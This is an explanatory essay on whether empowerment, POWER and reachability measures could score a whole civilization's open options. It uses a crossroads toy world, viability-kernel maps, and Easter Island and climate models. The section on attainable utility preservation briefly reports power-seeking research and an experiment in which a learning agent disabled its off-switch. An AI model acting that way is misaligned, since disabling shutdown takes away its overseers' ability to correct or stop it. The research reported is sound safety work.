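# Scaling empowerment, POWER and reachability measures from one agent to a whole civilization

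## Empowerment, POWER and reachability for a single agent

Empowerment, POWER and reachability are formal measures of how much an agent can still do from its current situation. Empowerment is how much the agent's actions can influence the future, measured in bits of information. POWER, capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word, is an average of how well the agent could do across many possible goals. Reachability describes which situations the agent can still get to, and how soon or how reliably. Researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence developed all three for single agents, mostly simulated ones that move around small grids. A civilization also acts and has futures open to it, so we can ask whether the same formulas could score one.

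People who think about the long-run future often do not know which future would be best, and a measure of the choices that remain is attractive because it does not require them to know. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society should handle the arrival of very capable AI, uses the word "viatopia" for a halfway condition from which society is likely to go on to one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody can yet describe that future. Similarly, a teenager with no idea what to do in life can still tell that an education will keep options open.

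Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying events that could force civilization onto a single trajectory, for instance by preventing autocracy after AI matches human abilities, putting off decisions about who governs space, and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. Each recommendation rests on a comparison of how many options different courses leave open, which people now make by judgement. If people could compute the options open to a society before and after a transition, they could partly evaluate the transition without first agreeing on the ideal society. They would still need to consider which options remain, because a society might keep many terrible futures open and lose the one good one.

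### A world small enough to score by hand

A traveller stands at a crossroads. Four roads lead from it, one to each of the towns A, B, C and D, and no road leads out of any town. A state is a complete description of this world at one moment. Only the traveller's position changes, so there are five states, the crossroads and the four towns. An action is something she can do in a state. At the crossroads she can take any of the four roads, and in a town she stays there whatever she does. A transition probability is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For now, each road leads to its town with probability 1. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, such as "at the crossroads, take the road to C". Mathematicians call a world of this form a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the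 present state and action, not on how the traveller got there.

The horizon is the number of future steps a measure covers. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away counts 0.81 times as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

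The modeller's choice to treat each town as a single state affects every score below. Listing each town's districts as separate states would increase the number of reachable states.

### Empowerment

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for one quantity that could guide any organism when it has no particular task. They noted that animals seek dominance, Othello players seek mobility (the number of moves open to them), and people and even states strive for money and control. Their rule of thumb was "everything else being equal, keep your options open". To make it exact, they treated the world as a noisy channel that carries information from the agent's actions to its later sensor reading. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information the agent can send through it.

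Capacity takes three definitions, all from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give them in order. Entropy is the uncertainty about an outcome S before anyone looks:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit and four equally likely towns have an entropy of two. Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once one learns which action A the agent took:

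$$I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any assignment of probabilities to the actions can produce. Put a sequence of n actions at one end and the state n steps later at the other, and the result is n-step empowerment:

$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid S_0 = s).$$

Each of the traveller's roads leads to exactly one town, so H(S | A) is zero, and the mutual information is largest when she makes the four towns equally likely. Her empowerment is therefore log₂ 4 = 2 bits at every horizon. A friend who had agreed on a code with her, and later learned only which town she was in, could read a two-bit message from it. When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can be in at the end of the horizon. Klyubin and colleagues calculated this for an agent on an endless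 grid that can step to any of four neighbouring cells or stay put. It can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 bits for one step and log₂ 61, about 5.93 bits, for five.

They then put a box on the grid. If the agent could push the box and sense its position, five-step empowerment next to the box rose as high as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now control the box's final position as well as its own. If the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. So empowerment depends on which parts of the world someone has chosen to include in the agent's sensor. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit in its formula with a "sensor" matrix, which selects the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control.

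The maximum in the definition keeps redundant actions from distorting the score. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picked actions uniformly at random, the mutual information would be close to zero. The maximising distribution gives the last action a probability of one half, so the capacity is exactly one bit, as it should be for an agent with two real choices. The paper accordingly describes empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of successor states. The maximising probabilities are used only to score the state, and the agent need not act on them.

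One feature of the 2005 definition suits a society badly. The agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and never looks up (engineers call this an open loop). *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces the repair to Capdepuy, who in 2011 brought in directed information, a sum over time of what the actions so far reveal about the next observation, given the observations before it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses this closed-loop form and scores the whole path in place of the endpoint:

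$$\max \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{0:t-1}) \;\le\; T\log_2 |\mathcal{A}|.$$

The bound on the right means that an agent with |𝒜| actions can never write more than log₂ |𝒜| bits per step. Salge and colleagues guessed that feedback would make little difference in most settings and would require much more computation. It makes no difference at the crossroads, because there is only one decision. A society constantly revises its plans, so the closed-loop form seems right for it in principle, however much computation that requires.

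### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, started from goals. One philosophical account treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they gave it a formula. A goal becomes a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state. For each R the optimal value V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total of reward that any policy can collect from state s. POWER averages this over a distribution of reward functions:

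$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big].$$

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. The fraction in front turns the total into a per-step average, which keeps the score finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose every state gets a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Whatever the draw, the traveller's best policy is to go to the town with the highest reward and stay there. From the next step onward she collects that reward forever, which is worth γ/(1 − γ) times the maximum, and the fraction in the formula cancels this factor exactly. What remains is the expected maximum of four uniform draws. The chance that k such draws all fall below x is xᵏ, so the expected maximum is

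$$1 - \int_0^1 x^k\,dx = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

One lasting outcome gives 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4 and four give 4/5. The traveller's POWER is 0.80 at every discount factor.

The formula can give positive POWER to an agent with no choices left, which matters more for a civilization than for a traveller. Once the traveller is in town A, she has no choices and her empowerment is zero, but her POWER is 0.5 because the randomly drawn reward for being there averages 0.5. A model that represented human extinction as a single inescapable state and drew rewards the same way would also give extinction a POWER of 0.5.

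The answer also depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal paid out only in town A, then being stuck in A would score highest. Turner and colleagues address this with a theorem that considers, for any bounded distribution of rewards, every way of permuting which states receive which rewards. If one state offers a copy of every worthwhile option that another offers, then at least as many of the permuted distributions give it the higher POWER as give it the lower. This is a strong result for someone who knows nothing about the goals in question, but it counts every permutation equally, and people's actual goals are not spread evenly across the permutations.

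POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues remark that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. They therefore define a second version, which averages over the policies an agent would actually find. Their example is a world with five final outcomes, two of which are hard to find among an astronomically long list of actions. With uniform rewards, the score in this world depends on what the agent knows. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2, one that has found the three easy outcomes scores 3/4, and one that knows the whole world scores 5/6.

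### Reachability, and the price of losing it

Reachability came into this literature as a way to stop robots from breaking things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state y from state x as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y and γᵣ is a discount factor for delay. At γᵣ = 0.9, each town has a reachability of 0.9 from the crossroads. At γᵣ = 1 delay costs nothing, and the formula reduces to the greatest probability of ever arriving. Adding up these undiscounted values over the four towns gives a count of 4.

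To judge an action, one could ask how easily the agent can get back to where it was. Krakovna and colleagues show that this is too crude, since every irreversible act receives the maximum penalty, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Their replacement, relative reachability, averages the losses over all states:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\,0\big),$$

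where s is the present state and s′ is a baseline for comparison. Suppose, for this comparison only, that the traveller has a fifth action: she can blow up the bridge on the road to D and find herself at a three-way crossroads. The world now has six states. Measured against the start and without discounting, blowing up the bridge loses her two of the six (the old crossroads and D), a penalty of 0.33. Walking straight to A loses her five, a penalty of 0.83. The cruder measure gives 1 for both.

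The baseline is hard to choose. If it is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent irreversible changes that other people want. In one test world, it can take a dish off a sushi belt before a hungry customer eats it. If the baseline is instead how the world would be had the agent never acted, an agent that has earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back and let it break. Krakovna and colleagues use the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing at its last step, and they add a forecast of delayed effects. It is unclear what doing nothing would mean for a whole civilization.

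A close relative of relative reachability replaces "can the agent still get there?" with "how well could the agent still do?". Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call it attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent its real task R and a set of auxiliary goals. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best discounted total attainable after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent then maximises

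$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

with λ setting how cautious it is. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary goal per state ("be there"), an inaction baseline and a penalty for losses only. Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well, because an agent that hides from its off-switch becomes *better* able to pursue its goals.

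Their experiments bear on the hope behind viatopia. The agent needed only five auxiliary goals to avoid damage, even though these were drawn at random and carried no information about what the designers wanted. If unrelated goals had nothing in common, it should have needed an enormous number. They attribute this result to a correlation between the ability to achieve one goal and the ability to achieve others, so that keeping options open for arbitrary goals tends to keep them open for the unknown right one. The evidence comes from a handful of tiny grid worlds, and in one of these the version of the agent that learned by trial and error still disabled its off-switch.

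### Where the scores part company

The scores agree on simple changes and disagree on others. The table gives the scores for the crossroads and three variants. The "bare count" is the number of towns the traveller has any chance of reaching, and the last column adds up undiscounted reachability over the towns.

| World | Empowerment | POWER | Bare count | Sum of reachabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
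| Four reliable roads to four towns | 2 bits | 0.80 | 4 | 4 |
| Two of the roads lead to the same town | 1.58 bits | 0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| The road to D ends in A half the time | 1.70 bits | 0.76 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Every road ends in a random town | 0 bits | 0.50 | 4 | 1 |

In the third row one road has become unreliable. The bare count stays at 4 because D is still possible, but empowerment falls because someone who finds the traveller in A can no longer be sure which road she took. She reaches the channel's capacity by taking the roads to B and C with probability 4/13 each, the road to A with 3/13 and the unreliable road with 2/13. The capacity is log₂ 3.25, so she has in effect 3.25 options. In the last row she has no control over where she ends up, yet the bare count is still 4. For the same reason, the number of futures that might happen to a civilization does not measure its freedom.

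Empowerment falls by one bit each time the number of lasting outcomes halves, however many there were to begin with. But POWER with uniform rewards cannot exceed 1, and if a civilization went from a million lasting outcomes to half a million, its POWER would fall only from 0.999999 to 0.999998. The losses that people worry about would therefore barely change POWER, unless the distribution of goals made some outcomes much better than others.

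Turner and colleagues object to empowerment for a reason that does not depend on noise. Suppose a traveller sleeps at one of two inns and then finishes her journey in one of two towns. In one world each inn has a road to only one of the towns, and in the other each inn has roads to both. Endpoint empowerment is one bit at every horizon in both worlds, although the traveller can choose her inn and town separately only in the second. POWER differs between the two worlds. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concludes that POWER "seems better" than empowerment as a measure of an agent's power. The objection is sound against the 2005 definition of empowerment but much weaker against the path version, which gives one bit in the first world and two in the second. Turner and colleagues allow that a change of this kind might work. The remaining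 difference is that POWER requires the modeller to provide a distribution of goals, while empowerment requires a choice of what to observe.

### What a civilization would need

The crossroads came with everything the formulas require. A civilization does not, and before any of the three could score one, somebody would have to supply:

- A description of states. The traveller had five. Somebody must decide which differences between two possible worlds count as differences.
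- A shared action space, meaning a list of the things the members can do together. The four roads were simply there, whereas what a billion people can do jointly depends on whether they can agree to do it.
- A rule for combining members. All three measures assume one agent with one policy, and POWER assumes in addition that a single goal governs each run. People have different goals and get in each other's way.
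- A horizon or a discount factor, which for a civilization may have to stretch over centuries.
- A way to compute the answer. An agent with five actions per step has almost ten million possible sequences over ten steps, and that is for one agent on a grid.

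## Describing the states of a civilization and counting those it can reach

Listing the states of a civilization requires choosing which variables to track, such as population, income, borders, languages and atmospheric carbon, and how finely to divide each one. Two careful people could choose very differently. Empowerment, POWER and reachability are all computed from this list, so it matters how much their values change when the list changes.

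### Four outcomes or four thousand

Suppose the four towns around the traveller's crossroads represent four lasting conditions that a civilization could settle into, with one decision leading to each. A second modeller distinguishes 1,000 variants of each condition. If town A is a world federation, for example, its variants might have different constitutions. The number of final states rises from 4 to 4,000, though the civilization has not changed.

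If people can choose the constitution as well as the federation, each of the 4,000 outcomes has an action that leads to it, so empowerment rises from log₂ 4 = 2 bits to log₂ 4,000 = 11.97 bits. POWER, with an independent uniform reward for every state, rises from 4/5 to 4,000/4,001, or about 0.9998.

Now suppose that people choose only among the four conditions and chance picks the variant, each with probability 1/1,000. The bare count is still 4,000, because every variant might happen. Empowerment stays at 2 bits. To see why, write T for the condition and V for the variant, and split what the final state reveals about the action A into two parts:

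$$I(A;\,T,V) = I(A;\,T) + I(A;\,V \mid T).$$

The last term is zero, because anyone who already knows the condition learns nothing more about the action from a variant that chance selected.

POWER falls to about 0.51 because each decision now leads at random to one of 1,000 variants, so its value is the average of 1,000 random rewards. A single uniform reward has a standard deviation of 0.289, and an average of 1,000 of them has a standard deviation of 0.289/√1,000 = 0.009. All four decisions therefore have an expected reward of almost exactly 0.5, and picking the best adds about 1.03 standard deviations, which gives 0.509. A civilization that still has all four choices scores barely more than the 0.50 of one with no choice.

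| Description of the final states | Bare count | Sum of reachabilities | Empowerment | POWER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 outcomes | 4 | 4 | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 4,000 variants, people choose | 4,000 | 4,000 | 11.97 bits | 0.9998 |
| 4,000 variants, chance chooses | 4,000 | 4 | 2 bits | 0.51 |

The count of states depends only on how many the modeller lists. Empowerment rises only if the modeller lists actions as well as states more finely and the final observation distinguishes the variants. For an observer who recognises a federation but cannot tell one constitution from another, empowerment is two bits in every row.

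POWER swings because each variant has its own independent reward, which amounts to assuming that people care as much about the wording of the constitution as about whether there is a federation. If nine tenths of the reward instead depends on the condition and one tenth on the variant, POWER is 0.82 when people choose the variant (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.999) and 0.77 when it is set by chance (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5), both close to the original 0.80. A modeller can therefore make POWER nearly insensitive to the level of detail, but only by stating how much people care about each difference between states.

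Uneven detail distorts the measure more than fine detail does. Suppose the modeller splits only A into 1,000 variants that people can choose among, and leaves B, C and D whole. In the bridge example, relative reachability gave a penalty of 0.33 for the loss of any one road. Now blowing up the bridge to D makes 2 of the 1,005 states unreachable, a penalty of 0.002, while blowing up the bridge to A makes 1,001 unreachable, a penalty of 0.996. The measure would give most protection to whatever the list of states describes in most detail, which might be constitutions if constitutional lawyers wrote the list, or wetlands if ecologists did.

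### Who picks the variables

Published descriptions of whole-civilization futures are much coarser than this. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) sorts them into four classes. In status quo trajectories, civilization stays broadly as it is. In catastrophe trajectories, events do it significant harm. In technological transformation trajectories, breakthroughs put it on a fundamentally different course, and in astronomical trajectories, it expands beyond Earth. A civilization that could reliably steer into any of the four would have 2 bits of empowerment over them. Ours has less because it cannot do this.

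The formulas also require mutually exclusive states, but these classes overlap. Baum and colleagues point out that a technological breakthrough could lead to catastrophe or to expansion into space. If the status quo excludes the other three classes while those three combine freely, there are eight possible combinations and the ceiling rises to 3 bits. The classes are also very broad. A measure defined on them would not distinguish human extinction from a collapse that permanently ends advanced civilization, because both fall under catastrophe, although the paper elsewhere treats them as separate targets for prevention.

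It is hard to decide what a more detailed list should include. Studies of the next few decades usually track population, economic production, quality of life and some natural resources. Baum and colleagues doubt that any of these will keep its meaning over very long periods, because our descendants might use different resources, or might not be people in a sense that makes a headcount useful. Their illustrative graph leaves the vertical axis unlabelled. Even the status quo is hard to define. It could mean that the state stays the same, that its trends continue, or that the trends in those trends continue. Baum and colleagues regard it as a matter of interpretation whether today's civilization continues the status quo of even 20 or 30 years ago.

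The choice of variables also depends on ethics. Someone who values total welfare needs to include population, while someone who values average welfare has less use for it. Someone who cares most about the worst-off needs to know how welfare is distributed. People slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food in 2012. If meat grown without animals replaced factory farming, the world would enter a new state under a list of variables that includes animal welfare, but might not under a list of only human variables. The modeller must also decide what counts as the civilization. Baum and colleagues count any civilization that traces back to the present human population, including one led by robots that our descendants build. Another modeller could count the same future as extinction, which would change the civilization's score.

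Whoever writes the state list therefore makes many of the value judgements that a measure of options was meant to postpone. The measures can still be useful, because people who disagree about the best society may agree on which variables matter, but they have to reach that agreement without the formula.

### Variety, and the case for simply counting

Counting states is an older idea than empowerment. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), called the number of distinguishable elements in a set its variety, and often gave it as a base-2 logarithm, in bits. He pointed out in the 1950s that variety depends on the level of detail, because two observers who can make different distinctions will report different varieties for the same set. One therefore has to specify the observer.

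His textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), also contains something close to a test for empowerment. To find out whether one part of a system affects another, an experimenter sets the first part to different values, starting everything else from the same condition each time, and checks whether the second part then varies too. If it does, Ashby wrote, a channel of communication runs from the first part to the second.

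Ashby's best-known result about variety concerns regulation. Suppose a regulator has R possible responses to D possible disturbances, and no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R. Under this condition, a government with 4 policies for 4,000 kinds of shock would face at least 1,000 different outcomes.

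Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, built a theory of organisations on this. A firm with 300 machines, each either running or stopped, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, about 10⁹⁰, and no manager could respond to each one separately. In his theory, managers therefore reduce the variety that reaches them, using summaries and thresholds, and increase the variety of their own responses, chiefly by letting subordinates make decisions. In the early 1970s he tried to apply the approach to Chile's state-run industries, but the 1973 coup ended the project.

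The firm's 300 bits are only an upper limit. Ashby insisted that to know how a whole behaves, one must know how its parts connect as well as how each part behaves. If a single switch powers all 300 machines and nothing else can stop them, the firm has two states, or one bit. Multiplying together the states of eight billion people would overstate a civilization's variety for the same reason.

Economists reached the counting rule from another direction, by asking when one menu of options gives a person more freedom than another. They call the menu an opportunity set, and Bervoets describes it as all the options among which an individual will choose. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three reasonable-looking axioms leave no alternative to counting:

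- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, since none of them involves a choice.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they compare.

The argument swaps options one at a time. The first axiom makes {A} and {C} equal, so adding B to both makes {A, B} equal to {B, C}. It also makes {B} and {D} equal, so adding C to both makes {B, C} equal to {C, D}. Hence {A, B} equals {C, D}, and the same method shows that any two menus of the same size are equal. The second axiom ranks {A, C} above {A}, and adding B to both ranks {A, B, C} above {A, B}, so larger menus always rank higher.

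When every outcome is certain, empowerment satisfies all three axioms, and so does POWER with independent uniform rewards. By the theorem, both must then rank menus by size. With k options, empowerment is log₂ k and POWER is k/(k + 1), and both increase with k. This supports the two measures if one accepts the axioms, though Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the resulting rule "naive".

The main reply is that the third axiom ignores how similar the options are. By the first axiom, a person who can travel only by train has as much freedom as one who can travel only in a blue car. If both are also offered a red car, the third axiom still ranks them equal, though one now has two ways of travelling and the other has only a choice of colour. The 1,000 constitutions are like the two cars if nobody cares about the differences between them. POWER can account for similarity if the modeller lets similar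 outcomes share a reward, because the train and the red car then score 2/3 together while the two cars score 1/2. Empowerment can account for it only if the modeller removes colour from what the agent observes.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to the first axiom instead. The rule counts three dreadful options as equal to three excellent ones, but someone choosing among the dreadful three hardly seems as free. For a civilization, this objection seems at least as serious as the one about similarity.

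Both replies assume that the options are known. *Freedom* (Ryan, 2012), a set of lecture slides on these rankings, opens with a finite set of options and the remark that "we take this as given". For a civilization, someone has to work out what the options are, and that depends on what it means for a state to be reachable.

### Three meanings of "reachable"

People who say that humanity "could" end poverty or settle Mars may mean quite different things:

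- Possible with luck: some plan gives the outcome a probability above zero.
- Achievable: some plan brings the outcome about with certainty, or with whatever probability the speaker thinks sufficient, so long as everything outside the plan behaves as the model expects.
- Guaranteed: some plan brings the outcome about whatever other people and nature do.

With different roads at the crossroads, the traveller's number of options depends on what "reach" means. The road to A is always open. The road to B has a gate, and the modeller expects the keeper to open it, although he could keep it shut. The third road crosses a marsh, from which one traveller in ten emerges at C and the rest end up in D. The traveller can reach all four towns with luck, and A and B by planning, but only A is guaranteed.

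An agent can plan on an uncertain outcome if failure is reversible. Suppose the marsh sends unlucky travellers back to the crossroads instead of to D. She can then keep trying, and after 22 attempts she has a 90 per cent chance of having reached C (1 − 0.9²²). Long-lived societies get many attempts at most things, so they can plan for outcomes that a single attempt would leave to luck, unless a failed attempt causes their extinction.

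The single-agent measures mostly use the middle meaning, since they assume that the modeller knows how the world responds to each action. None of them gives a worst-case guarantee. The distinction matters for a civilization because "we can avoid a nuclear war" is true in the first two senses but false in the third for anyone who does not control every launch. If the gatekeeper is one of the planners, the guaranteed towns include B.

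### Staying somewhere: viability kernels

Much of what people want for a civilization is a condition to stay in, such as a liveable climate or the absence of tyranny. Viability theory, a branch of control theory that the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed, handles this case. Given a set Y of acceptable states, its viability kernel is the set of starting points from which some policy keeps the system acceptable forever:

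$$\mathrm{Viab}(Y) = \{\,y_0 \in Y : \text{some path from } y_0 \text{ stays in } Y \text{ at all times}\,\}.$$

The related capture basin of a target set Z contains every state from which some policy reaches Z in a finite time. For a finite list of states, the kernel can be found by elimination. The procedure starts with all the acceptable states, removes any state from which every action leads off the remaining list, and repeats until no more states are removed. Far fewer states may remain than were acceptable, since a society can be comfortable today and have no policy that will keep it comfortable.

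*Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) uses these ideas to map a society's possible states, and is the nearest thing to a reachability analysis of a whole society. The map requires a model of how the world changes if people carry on as usual (the default), a list of ways to steer it (management), and a division of states into desirable and undesirable. The paper compares this to a boat on a river system, where drifting is the default, rowing is management, and desirable waters are sunny while the rest are dark. The main regions are as follows.

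| Region | What people can bring about from there |
| --- | --- |
| Shelter | Staying in the sun forever without rowing |
| Glade | Reaching a shelter without leaving the sun |
| Lake | Either staying in the sun by rowing forever, or reaching a shelter by way of the dark |
| Backwater | Staying in the sun by rowing forever, with no shelter in reach |
| Eddy | Returning to the sun again and again, but never staying |
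| Abyss | A limited time in the sun at best, before an unavoidable trench |
| Trench | Nothing but the dark |

"Upstream" covers every state from which people can reach a shelter, and "downstream" every state from which they can reach a backwater but no shelter. Both include dark stretches. People can move from upstream to downstream, and from there to the eddies, the abysses and the trenches, but cannot return. Heitzig and colleagues suggest a "machine world" as an example of a backwater, in which humanity controls nature in minute detail, has changed the ecosystems irreversibly, and can never stop managing them.

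In a lake, a civilization must choose between continuous management, which keeps conditions good until the management fails, and accepting a bad period to reach the permanent safety of a shelter. An average or a count would hide this dilemma. Heitzig and colleagues place solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, in a glade or a lake, because interrupting it would bring very rapid warming.

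They define reachability more strictly than the "achievable" sense above. A target counts as reachable only if small disturbances along the way cannot put it out of reach. This is a step towards a guarantee, but it does not protect against an opponent or a large shock.

### An island worked through

One of their examples is a model that the economists Brander and Taylor used to explain the rise and fall of the society on Rapa Nui (Easter Island). The state has two variables, a population x and a forest y:

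$$\dot x = \delta x + \varphi\gamma x y, \qquad \dot y = r y\,(1 - y/\kappa) - \gamma x y.$$

The dots mean rates of change. Without the forest the population shrinks, because δ is negative. Harvesting at rate γ feeds people, with φ converting timber into population growth. It also depletes the forest, which would otherwise regrow at rate r up to a ceiling κ. Management means switching the harvest rate from its default γ₀ to γ₁. A state is sunny if the population exceeds a floor and the forest is large enough to keep the population from declining too fast.

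Setting both rates of change to zero gives the point where the island comes to rest:

$$y^* = \frac{-\delta}{\varphi\gamma}, \qquad x^* = \frac{r}{\gamma}\left(1 - \frac{y^*}{\kappa}\right).$$

Heitzig and colleagues fix φ at 4 and r at 0.04 and consider four settings. The formulas give the resting populations below. The first row also has a larger forest ceiling (12,000 against 6,000) and a slower decline without food (δ = −0.1 against −0.15).

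| Harvest rate in millionths, default and managed | Resting population, default | Resting population, managed | Population floor | Where every state lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 2.8 | 4,792 | 3,656 | 1,000 | Upstream |
| 8 and 13.6 | 1,094 | 1,590 | 1,200 | Downstream |
| 8 and 16 | 1,094 | 1,523 | 4,000 | Eddies |
| 8 and 11.2 | 1,094 | 1,578 | 4,000 | Abysses and trenches |

In the first row the island drifts to a sunny resting point, so there is a shelter and every state leads to it. In the second row the island drifts to 1,094 people, below the floor of 1,200, so the islanders can stay in the sun only by managing forever. Permanent extra harvesting holds the population at 1,590.

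In the last two rows, neither harvest rate leads to a sunny resting point. With the larger increase, alternating between the two rates makes the population swing widely enough to rise above 4,000 repeatedly. With the smaller increase, the swings cannot be sustained and the island ends up permanently in the dark. More management power thus moves the island from the abyss to an eddy, where Heitzig and colleagues expect the best strategy to be a slow, violent oscillation, though islanders seem unlikely to choose it.

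The results depend on the floor as much as on the ecology. Lowering the floor from 1,200 to 1,000 in the second row makes the default resting point sunny, which changes the whole map from downstream to upstream even though the forest and the population stay the same. The floor is the only value judgment the method needs, a single line between acceptable and unacceptable, which is much less than POWER requires.

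### Where a three-variable model places the world

*Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) applies the same map to the planet. Its model has three variables: atmospheric carbon above the pre-industrial level, world economic output, and accumulated knowledge about renewable energy, which makes renewables cheaper. A state is sunny if it has at most 345 billion tonnes of excess carbon (about 450 parts per million of CO₂) and an output of at least $40 trillion a year, roughly the level in 2000. Humanity can halve the economy's basic growth rate of 3 per cent, halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, or mix the two.

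They classify the world of about 2015, with 240 billion tonnes of excess atmospheric carbon and annual output of $70 trillion, as a "lake", where people must choose between staying within the limits and reaching a state that needs no management. Restricting growth would keep the world within both limits, but people would have to manage a fossil economy forever. Promoting renewables would lead to a "shelter", where clean energy is so cheap that no policy is necessary, but the world would first exceed the carbon limit for a while. No mixture of the two policies reaches the shelter without exceeding that limit, and if people delay long enough they lose the choice.

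In this model, a fossil economy satisfies both the carbon limit and the output floor only if its basic growth rate is between about 2.5 and 2.96 per cent. The economy settles where climate damage cancels growth, at a carbon level proportional to the basic growth rate. At 3 per cent that level is 350 billion tonnes, just over the limit. At 1.5 per cent carbon falls to 175 billion tonnes, but output falls to $24 trillion, far below the floor. If Kittel and colleagues had set the carbon limit at 355 billion tonnes, the default fossil economy would have been a shelter.

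The world's position on the map is only as reliable as the data behind it. To estimate renewable knowledge, Kittel and colleagues took total past consumption of renewable energy, halved it to account for forgetting and halved it again to be cautious. For a safe level of CO₂, they chose the looser end of the range that scientists propose. A year earlier, Heitzig and colleagues, a team with two of the same members, had used the 2015 planetary boundaries, a set of proposed environmental limits, to judge that the Earth was already in the dark. Neither result is strong evidence of where humanity stands, since Kittel and colleagues call the model a first example and ask for a more complex one. Their work does show that such a map can be computed for a small model in which humanity steers as a single agent.

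### Counting places instead of states

In their 2016 paper, Heitzig and colleagues also define a port as a largest possible region in which people can move freely back and forth. This affects how to count the 4,000 variants. If the members of a world federation can amend their constitution whenever they like, all 1,000 constitutions belong to one port, and the civilization has four ports to choose among however finely the modeller describes them. If the first constitution is permanent, the federation alone has 1,000 ports, and arguably should, because nobody can reverse the choice.

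Counting ports thus replaces part of the modeller's judgement with a fact about the world: which changes are reversible. The count also fits a tension that Heitzig and colleagues describe between moving to a more desirable port and staying in one from which more of the map is reachable. But the modeller still has to choose the variables. The world moves to a different port when a language loses its last speaker, and also when a warehouse is demolished, if the states describe that warehouse and nobody can rebuild it exactly as it was.

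## The shared action space: what a civilization can do together

Kittel and colleagues could place the world on a map because their model treats humanity as a single decision-maker with a few options. In reality, a cut in growth or a switch to solar power consists of what billions of people do, and whether they can do it depends on how they settle who does what. A joint action combines one action from each member of a group. If 8 billion people have only two options each, there are 2 to the power of 8 billion joint actions, a number about 2.4 billion digits long. Anyone scoring a civilization has to decide which of these joint actions it can take.

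There are three reasonable answers:

- Every joint action that is physically possible, as if one plan told each person what to do. A group's empowerment on this assumption is its coordinated capacity.
- Whatever members can do while choosing independently of one another. This gives the uncoordinated capacity.
- Whatever the group's existing decision rules can produce. A council of five that needs unanimity can do less than one that needs three votes.

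The same people with the same technology can score very differently depending on the answer.

### Two keys and two switches

A vault opens only if two people turn their keys at the same moment. Under one plan, they can open it or leave it shut, so together they have 1 bit of empowerment. Now suppose one of them has no idea what the other will do and treats it as a coin toss. If she leaves her key alone, the vault stays shut. If she turns it, the vault opens half the time. Let q be the probability that she turns it, and let h(x) be the entropy of an event with probability x. The vault opens with probability q/2, and turning the key leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the result, so her actions and the outcome share

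$$I = h(q/2) - q$$

bits. This is largest at q = 0.4, where it equals 0.722 − 0.4 = 0.32 bits. The two holders' separate scores add up to 0.64, which is less than the 1 bit they have as a pair.

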